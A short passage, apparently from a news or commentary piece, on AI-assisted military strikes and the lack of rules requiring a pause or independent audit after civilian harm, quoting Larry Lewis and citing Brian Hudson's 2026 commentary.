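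Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking afterwards can't undo a strike, but it can prevent the same error in the next one if someone has the authority to pause the campaign during an investigation. In his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires such a pause or an independent audit after grave civilian harm.
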